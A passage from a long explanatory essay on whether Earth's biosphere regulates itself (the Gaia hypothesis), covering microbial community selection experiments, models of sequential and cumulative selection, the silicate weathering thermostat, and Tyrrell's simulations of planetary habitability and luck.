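The average effect was 0.249, which means selection did about 28 per cent better than random choice. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 7 per cent worse to 76 per cent better, so the experiments together do not establish that the method works. Much of the average came from the cycloheximide experiment, in which selected communities did nine times as well as the controls. Without it, the average improvement was about 9 per cent and narrowly missed statistical significance. The cycloheximide result came from a single selected line, so it is hard to know how much of it was due to luck.

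Yu and colleagues found that selection worked less well when the experimenters mixed the chosen communities before founding new ones, as the objection about too many parents predicts. Selection worked better when there were more communities to choose from. Both patterns remained without the cycloheximide experiment, though 12 experiments are few for such comparisons.

Whether selection works can also depend on timing. Wright, Gibson and Christie-Oleza (2019), in *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection*, bred microbial communities that were better at breaking down chitin, the tough material in insect shells. They succeeded only by repeatedly adjusting how long the communities grew before each transfer, because different microbes dominate at different stages.

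Researchers have since tried to control inheritance more closely. *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* (Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that started with 29 communities of four known species each. After every four days of growth, the researchers picked the ten communities that best broke down an industrial pollutant and used them as models for 29 new ones. They put equal amounts of each species into the new communities, so changes in the species' proportions during growth did not carry over. The method improved the breakdown of the pollutant, but it did so by replacing natural inheritance with a recipe the experimenters followed.

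An experiment on mice came closer to ordinary transmission. In *Selection and transmission of the gut microbiome alone can shift mammalian behavior*, Suzuki, Akbuğa-Schön and colleagues (2025) gave gut microbes to mice raised without any. They chose the two least active mice, passed their microbes to a new group, and did this for four rounds, using 311 germ-free mice in all. The mice came from an unselected stock, so their own genes could not respond to the selection. An earlier experiment of this kind on fruit flies had found no significant effect.

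The mice in the selected line became less active, whereas those in a line with randomly chosen donors did not. The evidence is modest, because the decline appeared only after the team corrected for body weight and batch differences (p = 0.017 after three rounds and 0.058 after four). These tests also compared each line with its own starting point, which is weaker than comparing the lines directly. Over the whole experiment, the rank correlation between donor and recipient activity was 0.19. This measures the continuity that Lenton asks for and suggests that it was real but weak.

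Suzuki and colleagues traced the effect to *Lactobacillus* bacteria and indolelactic acid, which the bacteria make. Giving mice either the bacteria or the acid was enough to make them less active. The experimenters chose among whole communities, but the trait they selected may have depended mainly on one kind of bacterium. *Translational microbiomes in agriculture* (2026) describes another unexpected result. Researchers who selected soil from plants that grew poorly in drought ended up accumulating pathogens.

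### From the breeder to nature

Darwin could argue from pigeon breeding to natural selection because pigeons reproduce whether or not anyone breeds them. The breeder only decides which ones do. Someone breeding microbial communities must also keep them apart in separate vessels, decide when a generation ends, and move samples of the chosen communities into fresh vessels. Without this work, there would usually be no distinct parent and offspring communities.

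A breeder can also select any trait, including ones that do not help the community. Communities that break down a fungicide go on to the next round only because the experimenter chooses them for it. To be selected in nature, a trait would have to help the community last or spread, as higher density does in the connected flasks. The laboratory work shows that communities can meet one requirement for natural selection, because they can differ in ways that they sometimes pass on, but it does not show that communities in rivers, soils and oceans meet the others.

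Some natural communities come close. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (2020) discusses beetles and other insects that carry mites, worms and microbes from one short-lived patch of food to the next. These organisms travel together, so the community in a new patch may have only one parent community or a few. Wilson and Sober argued that organisms that help the insect carrying them should do well, because the insect's success determines how many new patches they reach.

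Nothing carries the microbes of the open ocean in this way, but microbes in separate patches of soil or sediment might behave somewhat like the connected flasks. Even there, selection could improve only conditions that differ from place to place and that respond while the microbes changing them are still present. This excludes the levels of carbon dioxide and oxygen in the air. Lenton and colleagues accept that the world is effectively a single flask for such gases, and that their regulation needs another explanation.

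## Whether one system can improve through trial and error over time

If oxygen and carbon dioxide mix throughout the whole world, well-regulated regions cannot replace badly regulated ones. But a single system can still pass through a series of states, some of which last longer than others. Lenton and colleagues call this sequential selection. They took the idea partly from letters by the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who imagined that a complex system might "learn" through repetition over time alone. Hamilton was sure that natural selection, which works through repetition over both time and space, was much more powerful.

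### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to explain how a nervous system could come to regulate itself. He made it from four bomb navigation devices from the Second World War. Its four variables affected one another through feedback. Whenever a variable left a set range, the machine rewired its connections at random, and it repeated this until a wiring kept all four variables in range. An outside disturbance could upset this balance and restart the search.

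The homeostat has no way to predict which wirings will work. A wiring that fails triggers its own replacement, so the machine keeps changing until it reaches one that works. If one wiring in 20 is stable, the homeostat will need 20 attempts on average, even on its hundredth search, because it keeps nothing from earlier searches.

In the version that Lenton and colleagues propose for the Earth, evolution rewires the system. Microbes may evolve a new way of life that changes the climate. If the change helps them grow, they spread until the changed climate begins to limit their growth, and the climate settles as it does on a planet with only one kind of daisy. But the change may be harmful, and the harm may come too late to restrain the microbes or may trigger a positive feedback such as spreading ice. The planet could then freeze almost completely, leaving life in a few warm pockets, where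 it has little effect on the climate. When conditions recover, a different combination of organisms spreads, and the process starts again.

The comparison with the homeostat is imperfect. Ashby chose the range for his variables and made the machine rewire itself whenever a variable left that range. On Earth, only the decline of life triggers a reset, and the search ends if life dies out. If each reset carried a 10 per cent risk of total extinction, life would survive ten resets on only about 35 per cent of planets. Sequential selection therefore works only on planets where life survives every disaster.

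### Stability without improvement

Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, reduce sequential selection to a game. A player rolls a die, waits for as many steps as the number it shows, and then rolls again. The number stands for how long a stable period lasts. The average roll of a six-sided die is 3.5, but a six stays on show six times as long as a one. Someone who looks at the die at a random moment will therefore see, on average:

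(1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5² + 6²) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 91 ÷ 21 = 4.33

For a die with *M* faces, the average is (2*M* + 1)/3, however long the game goes on. An observer will probably find the die in one of its longer-lasting states, but later rolls are no better than earlier ones. Lenton and colleagues accept this limit, describing sequential selection as "satisficing rather than optimising". It can find an arrangement good enough to last but cannot refine it. At most, this version explains why people would be likely to find the Earth in a stable period, but it gives no reason to expect that the planet's regulation has improved.

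Arthur and Nicholson then add memory, meaning that something carries over from one state to the next. In one version of the game, the die starts with a single face and gains another each time it shows its highest number. The average number on show after *t* steps is now about:

(2 ∛(6*t*) + 1)/3

This gives an average of 12 after 1,000 steps and 121 after a million. The average never stops rising, but playing a thousand times longer raises it only about tenfold, because a die with more faces shows its highest number less often and each roll lasts longer.

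The rule about extra faces is based on the assumption that success widens the range of what can happen next. The argument for applying it to the Earth depends on whether something similar happens in a biosphere.

### The entropic ratchet

Arthur and Nicholson (2022), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, suggest that a single system can improve through trial and error, and explain why with an example from physics. A particle bounces around in a row of connected boxes, each larger than the one before. It soon leaves a small box by chance, but takes much longer to leave a large one. If the boxes have volumes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the particle moves freely between them, it will eventually spend 90 per cent of its time in the largest and less than 0.1 per cent in the smallest, even though no force pushes it towards the largest.

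Physicists describe this in terms of entropy. The entropy of an overall state, such as "the particle is in the fourth box", is the logarithm of the number of detailed arrangements that produce it. For a biosphere, the overall state includes the temperature, the composition of the air and the total amount of life, and each arrangement is a particular combination of organisms and surroundings. A large, varied biosphere can exist in far more arrangements than a small, simple one, so it has a larger box. Lenton calls the drift towards larger boxes an entropic ratchet. He adds that a biosphere can enlarge its own box, for example by evolving a better form of photosynthesis, or shrink it by making the planet less habitable.

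Shuffling the boxes would represent sequential selection without memory, since the particle would still usually be in a large box but would not tend to move in one direction along the row. Putting the boxes in order of size represents a system in which each state builds on the one before. Even then, "ratchet" is a little too strong a word, because the particle can always go back to a smaller box.

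### Core, cloud and quakes

Arthur and Nicholson tested the idea with Tangled Nature, a model of evolving species that Kim Christensen and colleagues introduced in 2002. Each individual has a genome of 20 binary digits, so there are just over a million possible species. The program repeatedly picks an individual that may reproduce, with a small chance of mutation, and another that may die. An individual's chance of reproducing depends on which other species are present. The program sets these influences at random, so a species is as likely to harm another as to help it. In Arthur and Nicholson's version, species can also improve or damage the environment for one another.

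The simulated communities soon divide into a core of a few abundant species that help one another and a cloud of many rare species. This lasts until a mutant appears that multiplies at the core's expense. As the core shrinks, the mutant loses the species it depended on, and before long no species dominates. Arthur and Nicholson call this collapse a quake. A new core then forms from the remaining species, including species that used to be rare. The combination that grows fastest takes over, which favours species that help one another and do not spoil their surroundings.

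A mutant can start a quake only if it gets enough help from the other species and the environment to overcome the effects of crowding. With the settings that Arthur and Nicholson used, the help *B* that it needs in a population of *N* individuals is:

*B* ≥ 0.1*N* + 0.000005*N*² − 1.39

In the model's units of fitness, this comes to about 50 with 500 individuals and 104 with 1,000. Larger populations are therefore harder to disrupt. They also produce more mutants, so the cloud, which acts as the system's memory, is more varied and contains more species from which the next core can form.

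Arthur and Nicholson ran the model 1,000 times, starting each run with 500 individuals of a single species. On average, the population and the number of species kept growing, but at a slowing rate, and the time between quakes increased.

They also ran a version without mutation. When a community died out, the program replaced it with a new random set of species. Average populations rose here too, because poor communities soon died out and the program kept replacing them until one lasted. But each new community inherited nothing from the one before. Communities that started with more species ended up larger and became stable sooner, which suggests why a varied cloud helps.

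Arthur and Nicholson define Gaia as a tendency for the amount, diversity and stability of life, and the habitability of its surroundings, all to increase. They measured habitability by how far the species raised the number of individuals the environment could support. In their model runs, habitability stayed positive but did not appear to rise. Lenton's summary of this line of work includes habitability among the things that tend to increase, but these runs support only the weaker claim that lasting communities tend not to damage their environment.

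The model also leaves out a difficulty that sequential selection was meant to overcome. In Tangled Nature, each species affects the environment immediately. On Earth, a gas may cause harm long after the microbes that released it have spread. A large population would then be no protection and might even make the harm worse.

Arthur and Nicholson point to several forms of memory that could preserve the Earth's diversity through a disaster. Many microbes can lie dormant in bad conditions. Researchers have often revived cells that were decades old, and some report finding living cells that had spent thousands or even millions of years in amber, ice or sediment. Plants and animals survived the ice ages in small refuges and spread again afterwards. Microbes also pass genes to unrelated species, so a useful gene can outlast the species in which it evolved.

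All of this preserves the parts from which regulation might be rebuilt, but not necessarily the regulation itself. Hermida and Okasha also caution that the link between diversity and resilience is less straightforward than it seems. They find it plausible that later states of the biosphere have been more resilient than earlier ones, but deny that this would show selection for resilience.

### The lock with 23 wheels

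The ratchet suggests that a single system can improve, but not how quickly. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, addresses this with a general account of improvement that requires neither a population nor reproduction. He says that a system undergoes cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary at random over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
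3. Each state tends to last about as long as the states shortly before it.

The third condition is memory, which the die lacks, so it meets only the first two. Van Valen's granite fails the first because weathering sorts existing grains and produces no new kinds. Arthur compares this process to a sieve.

To show how much difference memory makes, Arthur adapts an example Dawkins published in 1986. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each lettered A to Z, and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a phrase from *Hamlet*. Dawkins bred a population of phrases, but Arthur uses one lock and spins its wheels at random. In a random search, every wheel spins on every try, while in a cumulative search, a wheel stops once it shows the right letter.

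Let *L* be the number of letters in the phrase, *b* the number in the alphabet, and *p* the chance that a wrong wheel comes up right on a given try, which is 1/26 here. The average number of tries is:

| Search | Formula | Tries for 23 letters | Time at one try per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | *b*ᴸ | 3.5 × 10³² | 10²⁵ years |
| Cumulative, letters found in order | *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) | 576 | 10 minutes |
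| Cumulative, letters found in any order | about (ln *L* + 0.58)/*p* | 97 | a minute and a half |

If the letters must be set in order, each takes 26 tries on average, or 598 in total. The formula subtracts 22 because a single spin sometimes sets two or more neighbouring wheels correctly. This is the slowest kind of cumulative search and resembles cases where each step works only once the previous one is in place.

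If the letters can come in any order, each try tests all the wrong wheels at once. With *d* wheels still wrong, the next success takes about 1/(*dp*) tries. The total is therefore 26 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/23), or about 97 tries, where the sum in brackets is close to ln 23 + 0.58. The search slows near the end, and the last letter alone takes 26 tries, but it is still far quicker than guessing.

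A large population does little to help a random search. With a billion locks and a billion random tries at each, a search could be expected to find a phrase of only 12 letters. Arthur uses this against the idea of a "lucky Gaia", which holds that with so many planets, one was bound to be well regulated by chance. A trillion planets with one try each would find a phrase of only eight letters. This is a good argument if regulation requires many things to go right together. If a planet needs only a few, such as liquid water and rock that weathers, luck may be enough.

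### How much a system can forget

Memory does not have to be perfect. Suppose that a wheel showing the right letter sometimes spins again, with a chance *ν* on each try. Arthur calculates an error threshold, the highest value of *ν* at which the lock can still build on its earlier successes. When the letters can come in any order and every wrong wheel spins on every try, it is:

*ν*(threshold) = 1 ÷ [(*b* − 1)(*L* − 1)]

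For the 23-letter phrase, the threshold is 1 ÷ (25 × 22), or 1 in 550. At that rate, each wheel is right 22/23 of the time in the long run, and the whole phrase appears about 36 per cent of the time. If correct wheels spin again ten times as often, each is right only 69 per cent of the time, and the whole phrase appears on about one try in 5,500. A longer phrase needs a better memory, since doubling its length roughly halves the threshold.

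By analogy, a biosphere could accumulate complex regulation only if disasters destroyed very little of what it already had. Nobody knows whether the Earth's losses have been small enough for this to happen.

The lock also holds each correct letter as soon as it appears, and a biosphere may have no equivalent. A component of planetary regulation would be held in this way only if it made the planet more stable by itself, before the other components existed. If the components worked only in combination, the search would be random again. Biologists faced the same problem with the eye and solved it by showing that simpler eyes are useful too. Defenders of Gaia would need a similar series of steps for the climate, which Arthur does not claim to have. He presents cumulative selection as a framework that makes such explanations possible, and treats whether any of them is correct as an empirical question.

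A state can also last a long time without being good for life. Arthur uses "adaptation" for any feature that makes a state last longer. On that definition, the ice on a frozen planet is an adaptation, because it reflects sunlight and keeps the planet frozen. He acknowledges that the longest-lasting states need not have the most life. In Tangled Nature, states with more life last longer because crowding keeps newcomers out, but nothing guarantees this on a real planet.

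### Lessons and entrance exams

Hermida and Okasha object that none of this is natural selection, because it explains the wrong kind of fact. They rely on Lewontin's distinction between transformational and variational explanations, which the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated with a school class whose members are all unusually good at music. One possible explanation is that each child had years of lessons. This is transformational because it describes how each individual changed. Another is that the school admits only children who pass a difficult music exam. This is variational because it explains why the class contains these children rather than others, but not how any of them learned to play.

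Natural selection explains why a population contains individuals with a certain trait instead of different individuals without it. Even when only one dodo was left, its inability to fly was still explained by which kinds of dodo had survived and bred. Sequential selection, however, explains why the Earth's biosphere has stabilizing feedbacks when the same biosphere might have lacked them. Hermida and Okasha conclude that it is transformational, meaning that it explains how a single thing changes, and that it cannot give the biosphere adaptations in the Darwinian sense.

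Hermida and Okasha are right that the explanation is transformational, but they also say that such explanations can be good science. Lessons do make children better at music, for example. Their argument therefore leaves open whether the ratchet works.

Arthur replies that selection requires several options, not several individuals, just as a diner can choose among several dishes with only one copy of the menu. He also argues that natural selection is a special case of cumulative selection, in which the system is a whole population and its state is the mix of traits in it. If *p* now stands for the share of the population with a useful trait, and *s* for the advantage the trait gives, the share grows at the rate *sp*(1 − *p*). The population's state lasts longer when this rate is lower.

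The fit is looser than Arthur suggests. The rate is equally low when 1 per cent of the population has the trait and when 99 per cent has it, so by his measure both states are equally persistent. Yet natural selection moves the population from the first state to the second because individuals with the trait leave more offspring, which his measure does not capture.

### Selection or luck

Hermida and Okasha's other objection concerns drift, which is change in a population through chance alone. A standard result in population genetics is that selection dominates drift when 4*N*ₑ*s* is well above 1. *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which chance would have the same influence, and *s* is again the advantage of the trait. For an advantage of 1 per cent, 4*N*ₑ*s* is 400 in a population of 10,000, so selection decides the outcome. In a population of 10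 it is 0.4, and chance matters more.

Setting the effective population size, *N*ₑ, to 1 in the formula would suggest that luck governs the fate of a single biosphere unless the advantage is huge. Hermida and Okasha are unsure whether the formula applies, with reason, because it describes copies of genes passing from one generation to the next. They put more weight on the problem that a single biosphere offers nothing to compare, which they illustrate with a coin tossed only once. Arthur's definition of selection excludes drift by requiring that states differ in their probability of lasting, but it does not help anyone recognize selection.

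The problem is less severe for sequential selection than for a single act of survival, because a system that has been reset several times has a record of repeated trials. Suppose a planet has had five stable periods. If their lengths were independent and memory made no difference, the chance that each would be longer than the one before is 1 in 120. Such a run would be some evidence that the system had improved, but it would not show why. The evidence from a real planet would be weaker, because the latest period is unfinished and observers may exist only on planets where that period has been long.

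### Whether Gaia needs Darwin

Arthur and Wilkinson hold that Gaia need only be consistent with Darwinian theory, and they think arguing over the label "Darwinian" has distracted people from the mechanism. They compare Gaia with an economy. People say both that unemployment caused a recession and that a recession caused unemployment, and nobody objects that an economy can't be a cause because it consists of individual buyers and sellers.

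The two sides disagree less than they appear to about what to call the process. Lenton grants that a single Gaia, by definition, cannot evolve by natural selection at the level of the whole system, and says he cares only about what the mechanism can explain. He notes that physicists have found the same slow, stepwise settling in superconductors as a magnetic field gradually penetrates them, which still needs explaining even though nobody would call it Darwinian.

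The dispute about the mechanism is harder to settle because it depends on facts about the Earth. Sequential selection could have improved the planet's regulation if enough of the system survived each upheaval, if partial regulation was better than none, and if the states that lasted were also good for life. The models show what would happen under these conditions, but they don't show that the Earth has met them.

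If the biosphere has improved through trial and error, its regulation could exist partly because of its effects. The homeostat keeps its final wiring because that wiring holds the variables within range; otherwise the machine would have replaced it. In the same way, a feedback that steadied the climate might still be operating because arrangements without it broke down. This explanation doesn't require the Earth to have rivals or offspring, and it recovers part of what Lovelock and Margulis meant by "for the biosphere". To support it, geologists would have to find such breakdowns in the Earth's past and show that more stable arrangements followed them.

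## What the Earth's history shows about regulation

Geologists have found the kind of breakdowns that sequential selection requires. Ice covered most or all of the planet early in the Proterozoic eon (about 2.5 billion to 540 million years ago) and again near its end. The climate recovered each time, but life may have contributed little, because a chemical process that needs no organisms can thaw a frozen planet and cool an overheated one.

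### The weathering thermostat

Rainwater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, which makes it slightly acidic, and slowly dissolves the silicate minerals that make up most rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they form calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone. With CaSiO₃ standing in for silicates in general, the two steps are:

on land: CaSiO₃ + H₂O + 2CO₂ → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + SiO₂

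in the sea: Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ → CaCO₃ + H₂O + CO₂

The first step uses two molecules of carbon dioxide and the second releases one, so together they remove one molecule from the air. Some of the limestone later sinks into the Earth's interior with the seafloor. Heat there drives out the carbon dioxide, and volcanoes return it to the air.

Warmth speeds up weathering on land and brings more rain, so a warmer planet loses carbon dioxide faster and cools. On a frozen planet, weathering almost stops while volcanoes keep releasing carbon dioxide, until enough has built up to melt the ice. These processes can also make the climate cycle instead of keeping it steady. *Not Earth-like Yet Temperate* (2026) describes how weathering can remove so much carbon dioxide that ice spreads over the planet, after which volcanic gas melts it and the cycle begins again.

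James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting put the feedback into an equation in 1981. Coy, Kite and Graham (2025), in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, give it in this form:

*W* = *kq* e^((*T* − 12)/17.7) (*C*/280)^0.3

*W* is the rate of weathering, *k* measures how easily the rock weathers, and *q* is the amount of water running off the land. *T* is the average temperature in °C, and *C* is the carbon dioxide in the air in parts per million. In this model, weathering increases by about 15 per cent for each degree of warming, but Coy and colleagues also report a recent estimate of only 3.2 per cent. If volcanoes began to release 10 per cent more carbon dioxide, the planet would have to warm by about 0.7 degrees before weathering matched the increase, or by about 3 degrees if the lower estimate is right.

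The main reason for thinking that the Earth has a thermostat is that its climate could fail quickly without one, yet its oceans have lasted for about four billion years. In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell (2020) cites a calculation from the 1990s of how quickly the oceans could be lost. They would freeze within a few million years if carbon left the air and oceans 25 per cent faster than it entered, and boil away within a few tens of millions of years if it entered 25 per cent faster than it left.

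Two recent models of lifeless planets give different impressions of how reliable the thermostat is. The simulated Earth of Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues stayed between 12 and 24 °C for 4.5 billion years, with only carbon dioxide and water vapour as greenhouse gases, but it had no moving continents. Coy and colleagues simulated continents as disks that drift and collide at random. Collisions matter because weathering gradually uses up the minerals in soil, and the mountains that collisions raise expose fresh rock.

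When only collisions supplied fresh rock, 16 per cent of the planets went four billion years without freezing over or becoming too hot for complex life. The figure rose to 95 per cent when old soils always kept a little fresh mineral, which wind-blown dust and erosion might provide. It fell to 32 per cent with a brightening sun. These figures probably understate the chances of life, because the team counted complete freezing as a catastrophe and the Earth appears to have survived it. They suggest that a lifeless planet can stay habitable but is not certain to.

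### What life adds

Plant roots and soil microbes speed up weathering by breaking up rock and making soil water more acidic. This improves temperature regulation only if the effect grows as the planet warms. If plants instead doubled the rate of weathering at every temperature, the planet would cool until weathering again removed carbon dioxide only as fast as volcanoes supplied it. The cooling would be about 5 degrees if weathering increases by 15 per cent per degree of warming. The planet would then respond to disturbances much as before.

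Plants may have such an effect, since many grow better in warm, wet conditions. *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* (2025) describes how more vegetation can bring more rain and so more weathering. But plants also release water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and darken the land so that it absorbs more sunlight. The net effect depends on which influence is stronger.

Life's contribution is clearer in the sea, where plankton make the climate steadier as a by-product of forming carbonate shells. When carbon dioxide builds up, the water becomes more acidic and less calcium carbonate settles on the seafloor, which lets the ocean take up more of the gas. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, note that this feedback has worked relatively quickly only for about 200 million years, since plankton in the open ocean began to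 make these shells.

The thermostat can also harm life. As the Sun brightens, weathering offsets some of the warming by removing carbon dioxide, which plants need. Land plants will eventually die of either heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) estimates that they will probably survive for at least another billion years.

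### Signs of regulation

Defenders of Gaia point first to the long survival of liquid water, but the models without life weaken that argument. The recycling of elements is better evidence of life's influence. Volcanoes supply less than 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while plants and algae take up roughly 100 billion, so living things must reuse the same carbon many times. This recycling explains how the Earth supports so much life, but it doesn't show that conditions are steady. In the Flask model, recycling emerged from ordinary competition for food even in runs that ended in a crash.

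Oxygen is a better example of regulation. When oxygen produced by life builds up, it reacts faster with minerals and old organic matter in exposed rock, which uses it up. Donoghue and colleagues report that Kasting and a co-author think this feedback held oxygen at about a tenth of its present level for much of the Proterozoic. Though stable, that level would suffocate most animals alive today.

Feedback between nitrogen-fixing microbes and their competitors keeps the ocean's nitrogen roughly in proportion to its phosphorus. Even Tyrrell accepts this, but he denies that the feedback resembles the homeostasis of a body, because the limits on different microbes' growth are enough to explain it. Both sides of the debate agree that living things stabilize the ratio, so their disagreement is about what to call the feedback.

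Lenton also cites the fossil record of the past 540 million years, in which species have become more diverse and the background rate of extinction (the rate outside mass extinctions) has fallen. A steadier environment could explain the fall, but so could selection by survival, if the groups most prone to extinction disappeared early.

### Tyrrell's case against

Tyrrell tested the Gaia hypothesis against a wide range of evidence in his book *On Gaia* (2013) and concluded that life and the environment merely evolve together. In Boyle's summary, one of Tyrrell's main arguments is that the global glaciations show that temperature was not under control, so luck must have been decisive in life's survival. Another is that evolutionary innovations have changed the planet in ways that harmed life at least as often as they helped it.

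Some evolutionary innovations may have caused the glaciations. Tyrrell attributes extreme cold periods to the evolution of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and, much later, to the spread of the first forests. According to Donoghue and colleagues, methane from microbes probably warmed the early Earth, and rising oxygen would have removed some of it, which could have cooled the climate enough to help ice reach low latitudes.

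According to Boyle, defenders of the hypothesis reply that regulation has improved since the glaciations, and that imperfect regulation is still regulation. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If steady periods count as evidence of regulation and disasters count as evidence that regulation was still developing, no climate history could count against it. Boyle himself asks how anyone should calculate the tally.

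Tyrrell's argument about comfort avoids this problem because it concerns the Earth as it is now. *Toby Tyrrell's On Gaia* (Tyrrell, 2013) reports that the data cast doubt on the claim that the planet is especially comfortable for life. A slightly warmer planet with more carbon dioxide would probably produce more plant matter. Times Higher Education's review, *On Gaia*, adds that more usable nitrogen would probably also allow more life. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but growth in much of the sea stops for lack of usable nitrogen. Organisms seem well matched to the Earth because they have adapted to it.

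This is strong evidence against the 1974 claim that life keeps conditions at their most favourable. It also conflicts with the suggestion in *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* that the biosphere may have moved the climate towards its own optimum. But it does not affect Lovelock's later claim that conditions are tolerable, or the claim that life damps disturbances, because conditions can be tolerable and stable without being optimal.

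The palaeontologist Peter Ward goes further than Tyrrell and argues that life tends to undermine the conditions it needs. He calls this the Medea hypothesis, after the mother in Greek myth who kills her children. Boyle thinks there is a credible case that life, especially complex life, is at least as likely to drive itself extinct as to keep its planet habitable. This might be so because, as in the free-rider calculation, selection can spread a harmful waste product as easily as a useful one. Life's survival for about four billion years does not refute Ward, because observers would find a long history of life on their own planet even if he were right about most planets.

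### Why survival is weak evidence

Anthropic bias arises because observers can exist only where conditions allow them to. Suppose that, on one theory, good regulation keeps half of all inhabited planets habitable for billions of years. On a rival theory, planets have no regulation, and only one in a million stays habitable that long, by luck. If we picked a planet at random and found that it had stayed habitable, this would favour the first theory by 500,000 to 1. But observers who look at their own planet's history will find that it has stayed habitable whichever theory is true, so this finding favours neither, provided that there are enough planets for some to be lucky. Tyrrell notes that our galaxy alone is estimated to have billions of small, rocky planets at suitable distances from their stars.

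In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, Tyrrell writes that Earth scientists rarely discuss this bias, though astronomers do. At one meeting, the audience dismissed his suggestion that chance might have played a part. In response, he built a model in which he could count the failures as well as the successes.

### Rerunning a hundred thousand planets

Tyrrell's model follows a planet's average temperature *T* for three billion years:

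rate of change of *T* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

The function *f*(*T*) combines all of the planet's feedbacks. Tyrrell chose 2 to 20 temperatures, evenly spaced from −10 to 60 °C, gave each one a random rate of warming or cooling, and joined the rates with straight lines. These rates determine which temperatures, if any, are attractors. The term *φt*, where *t* is time and *φ* is random for each planet, represents a slow trend such as the brightening of a star.

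Each run began at a random temperature. On average, the planet then received about 12,000 small shocks of around 2 degrees, 220 medium ones of around 8, and two or three large ones of around 32, representing events such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. The planet failed if its temperature ever left the range from −10 to 60 °C.

Tyrrell generated 100,000 planets and ran each one 100 times, keeping its feedbacks and trend the same but changing its starting temperature and shocks. Only 1.45 per cent of the ten million runs succeeded. The table compares the results with what we would expect if the same number of successes had depended entirely on luck or entirely on the planets' properties:

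| | Luck alone | Properties alone | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets that succeeded at least once | 77% | 1.45% | 8.7% |
| Planets that succeeded all 100 times | none | 1,450 | 1 |
| Chance that a planet that succeeded once would succeed again | 1.45% | 100% | 39% |

A planet that had succeeded once was about 27 times as likely to succeed as an average planet, but it would probably still fail on a second run. Tyrrell varied the assumptions in 37 ways, and the results always fell between the two extremes. He concludes that the Earth's success was probably not inevitable.

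Noah Planavsky of Yale told Eos that the study was "paradigm-shifting", while the geophysicist David Waltham was more reserved. A mixed result is not surprising in a model that combines random feedbacks with random shocks, and the exact figure of 39 per cent depends on how Tyrrell chose the feedbacks and shocks. He assumed that feedbacks were as likely to destabilize a planet as to stabilize it, although hot planets always radiate more heat than cold ones. He also tested a bias towards stabilizing feedbacks, and it did not change the overall conclusion.

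The simulation shows that luck could have played a large role in a record of survival like the Earth's. It can't show how large that role was on Earth, or how much life contributed, because *f*(*T*) does not distinguish feedbacks that involve life from those that don't.

### Fluctuations in the temperature record

Arnscheidt and Rothman looked for signs of regulation in how the Earth's temperature has varied. This largely avoids anthropic bias, because observers need a planet that stays habitable, whatever pattern its temperature changes follow.

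A temperature that nothing regulates should behave like a random walk, the path of someone who takes every step in a random direction. The typical change Δ*T* over a period of length Δ*t* then follows the rule:

Δ*T* ∝ (Δ*t*)^*H*, with *H* = ½

Over a period 100 times as long, the typical change is ten times as large. With a single stabilizing feedback, *H* falls to −½ over periods much longer than the feedback takes to act, so the fluctuations shrink as the period gets longer. Several partial feedbacks acting at different speeds can give any value of *H* between −½ and ½.

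The team used four records of oxygen isotopes in the shells of seafloor organisms, which vary with temperature, and one record from Antarctic ice. Together, these cover up to 66 million years. For each length of time, they compared the average temperature in the first half of the period with the average in the second half. They found three patterns:

- Below about 4,000 years, fluctuations grew like a random walk.
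- Between about 4,000 and 400,000 years, they hardly grew at all (*H* was close to zero).
- Above about 400,000 years, they grew like a random walk again.

Feedback from weathering, which takes roughly 100,000 years to act, should have the most effect in the middle range of timescales. The shorter timescales in that range fit the mixing of the ocean and the response of carbonate on the seafloor. This is the best evidence that something has regulated the Earth's temperature. Most of the likely mechanisms can work without life, although shell-making plankton probably sped up one of them.

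The return to a random walk is harder to explain, because weathering should still act over longer periods. Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that weathering keeps returning the climate to an equilibrium temperature, but that this temperature drifts as mountains rise or new plants evolve, as if someone kept turning the dial of a working thermostat at random.

Their suggestion also helps answer an objection to the weathering thermostat. Tyrrell points out that weathering should have slowed over the past 66 million years if it were opposing the Earth's cooling, but it does not seem to have done so. If the rock became easier to weather, however, the planet would cool until weathering again removed carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supplied it, so the rate of weathering would stay the same while the temperature fell.

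Arnscheidt and Rothman found no sign that anything limits the slow drift. In their simple illustrative model, the unregulated part of the temperature typically changes by 1.5 degrees in a million years. If the drift continued in the same way for a billion years, the typical change would be about 47 degrees, enough to make many planets uninhabitable. They did not intend the model as a forecast, and the records cover less than 2 per cent of the Earth's history. An undiscovered feedback may limit the drift over longer periods. If none does, chance has helped keep the planet habitable, as Tyrrell argued.

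A single disturbance can also show which feedbacks were operating. About 55 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed the planet rapidly. Arnscheidt and Rothman cite evidence that carbonate later built up at greater depths on the seafloor than before, which would be expected if faster weathering had washed extra minerals into the sea. Other researchers attribute much of the recovery to the burial of dead organic matter, which removes carbon that photosynthesis has taken from the air. If they are right, life helped to reverse the warming.

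### Lenton's predictions

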